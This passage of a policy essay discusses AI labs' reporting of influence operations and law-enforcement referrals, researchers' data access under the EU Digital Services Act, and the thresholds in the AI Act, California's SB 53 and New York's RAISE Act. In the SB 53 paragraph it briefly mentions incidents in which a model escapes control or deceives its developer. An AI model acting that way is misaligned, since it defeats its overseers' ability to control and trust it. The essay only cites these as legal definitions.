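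OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These reports should include the number of referrals by country and, where police will share it, the number that concerned a real threat. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether the new criteria are preventing attacks or sending police to the homes of novelists and people in distress.

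Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks in late 2026, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral. One user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. The company may have had good reason to act, but a published threshold would have been especially useful because it was judging a threat against its own leader.

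These thresholds concern violence, and few influence operations would meet them. Labs shouldn't lower the threshold for political deception, which is often legal. In some countries the police run influence operations or jail the people those operations target, so a referral to the police could do more harm than the propaganda. A lab should therefore have separate rules for propaganda, fraud and threats to life.

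### What researchers can see

Outside researchers have repeatedly corrected or extended what platforms said about influence operations. In October 2017, after Facebook had estimated that 10 million people saw Russian ads, Jonathan Albright of Columbia University used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that tracked public posts, to study the ordinary posts on six of the Russian Pages. He found that people had shared the Pages' content hundreds of millions of times, The Washington Post reported. Facebook soon cut off access to that data, saying it was fixing a bug. An independent researcher later helped Twitter discover that it had mistaken Venezuelan accounts for Russian ones.

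Much of this access has disappeared. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in early 2023, and the packages it offered for large-scale research cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that had embarrassed the company. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, offers extensive data but requires an application, and most journalists do not qualify. Meta continued to widen researchers' access in late 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

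AI labs have less public data to offer than social platforms do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a standing program that gives vetted researchers data on banned accounts. Anthropic publishes aggregated data on how people use Claude for work and could do the same for misuse. A dataset might list the month, language, type of task and reason for each ban without quoting any conversation. For suspected influence operations, a few approved researchers could examine selected prompts in a secure facility and publish any disagreements with the lab's conclusions.

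Europe may soon force OpenAI to go further. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The additional duties apply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections, and whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service, which excludes a propagandist's chats.

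The designation may not give researchers of influence operations the evidence they need most, because it is based on ChatGPT's search function, and an operator typically asks the chatbot to write comments without searching for anything. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* says that the Commission can also investigate related systems. Even then, OpenAI could ask for changes to a data request that would expose confidential information or weaken its security. The first request for data on banned accounts will be an important test of researchers' access.

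In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The other grounds were misleading verification badges and an inadequate ad archive.

### What the law requires labs to report

Several laws now require AI labs to disclose risks or incidents, but their authors were mostly thinking of other dangers. For an ordinary influence operation, such as a contractor using a chatbot to write political posts that few people read, the duties are as follows:

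| Law | What it requires | Must the lab report the operation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Moderation totals; for the largest services, also risk assessments, yearly independent audits and data for researchers | No separate report; it may appear in totals or a risk assessment |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assessment of the most serious risks from the most capable models; reports of serious incidents | Almost never |
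| California's SB 53, in effect from January 2026 | Safety frameworks; reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No |

The DSA comes closest, because it requires the largest services to consider how deliberate manipulation affects elections and public debate. An auditor could check whether OpenAI's account of that risk matches its internal records. But the law does not require a public list of operations, and its rules on risk assessments, audits and researchers' access to data apply only to services above the size threshold.

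The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The other three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Assessing whether a model could manipulate a population is different from reporting each customer who tries. The AI Act defines serious incidents as those involving deaths, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category might require a lab to report a campaign that harassed a dissident, but probably not one that posted 50 unread comments about a tariff.

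SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The other kinds involve a model that is stolen, escapes control or deceives its developer, and they count only if they cause injury or raise the risk of catastrophe. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 would probably not have qualified, although it was far more serious than most influence operations. The RAISE Act uses similarly high thresholds.

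### Whether reporting should be mandatory

The main argument for a legal duty is that voluntary disclosure puts honest companies at a disadvantage, and that companies can drop it when it becomes expensive or awkward, as platforms did. A law could require every large lab to keep the kind of short public register described earlier, and give an auditor enough access to find missing entries.

Labs already handle much larger numbers of mandatory reports. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, and in the first half of 2026 OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports and Anthropic 15,079. This is a limited precedent for a duty to report influence operations, which are harder to identify. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from software that matched uploads against known illegal images, while identifying an influence operation takes an investigator's time and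 judgment, and the content is often legal. The register would still add little work for operations that a lab had already investigated, and lawmakers could exempt small companies.

A law that requires labs to report only the influence operations they find could also encourage them to stop looking. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring large labs to publish how many investigators they employ and the results of tests with simulated operations. These rules would still not cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

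Privacy is a weaker objection to a register than to sharing case files. An entry can give an approximate number of accounts, a country or region and the type of activity without identifying anyone. The law should not require labs to hand over conversations or customers' names to the agency that maintains the register.

State pressure is harder to deal with. O'Leary's letter came two days after Canadian ministers met OpenAI, and according to a headline in The Logic, the federal government had threatened legislation unless the company made changes. Those ministers were responding to a mass killing, but another government could use the same leverage to make a lab treat an exiled opposition group as a foreign influence operation. A mandatory report to the security services would then give them a list of dissidents.

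US courts may also object to reporting requirements. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as disinformation, finding that those parts probably compelled platforms to speak on controversial subjects. A requirement to report networks of fake accounts might fare better if it were based on deceptive behavior rather than opinions, but "influence operation" is a disputed label. Lawmakers could ask each lab to report counts using its own published definition of the term. That would make labs harder to compare, but it would keep the government from deciding which political campaigns are legitimate.
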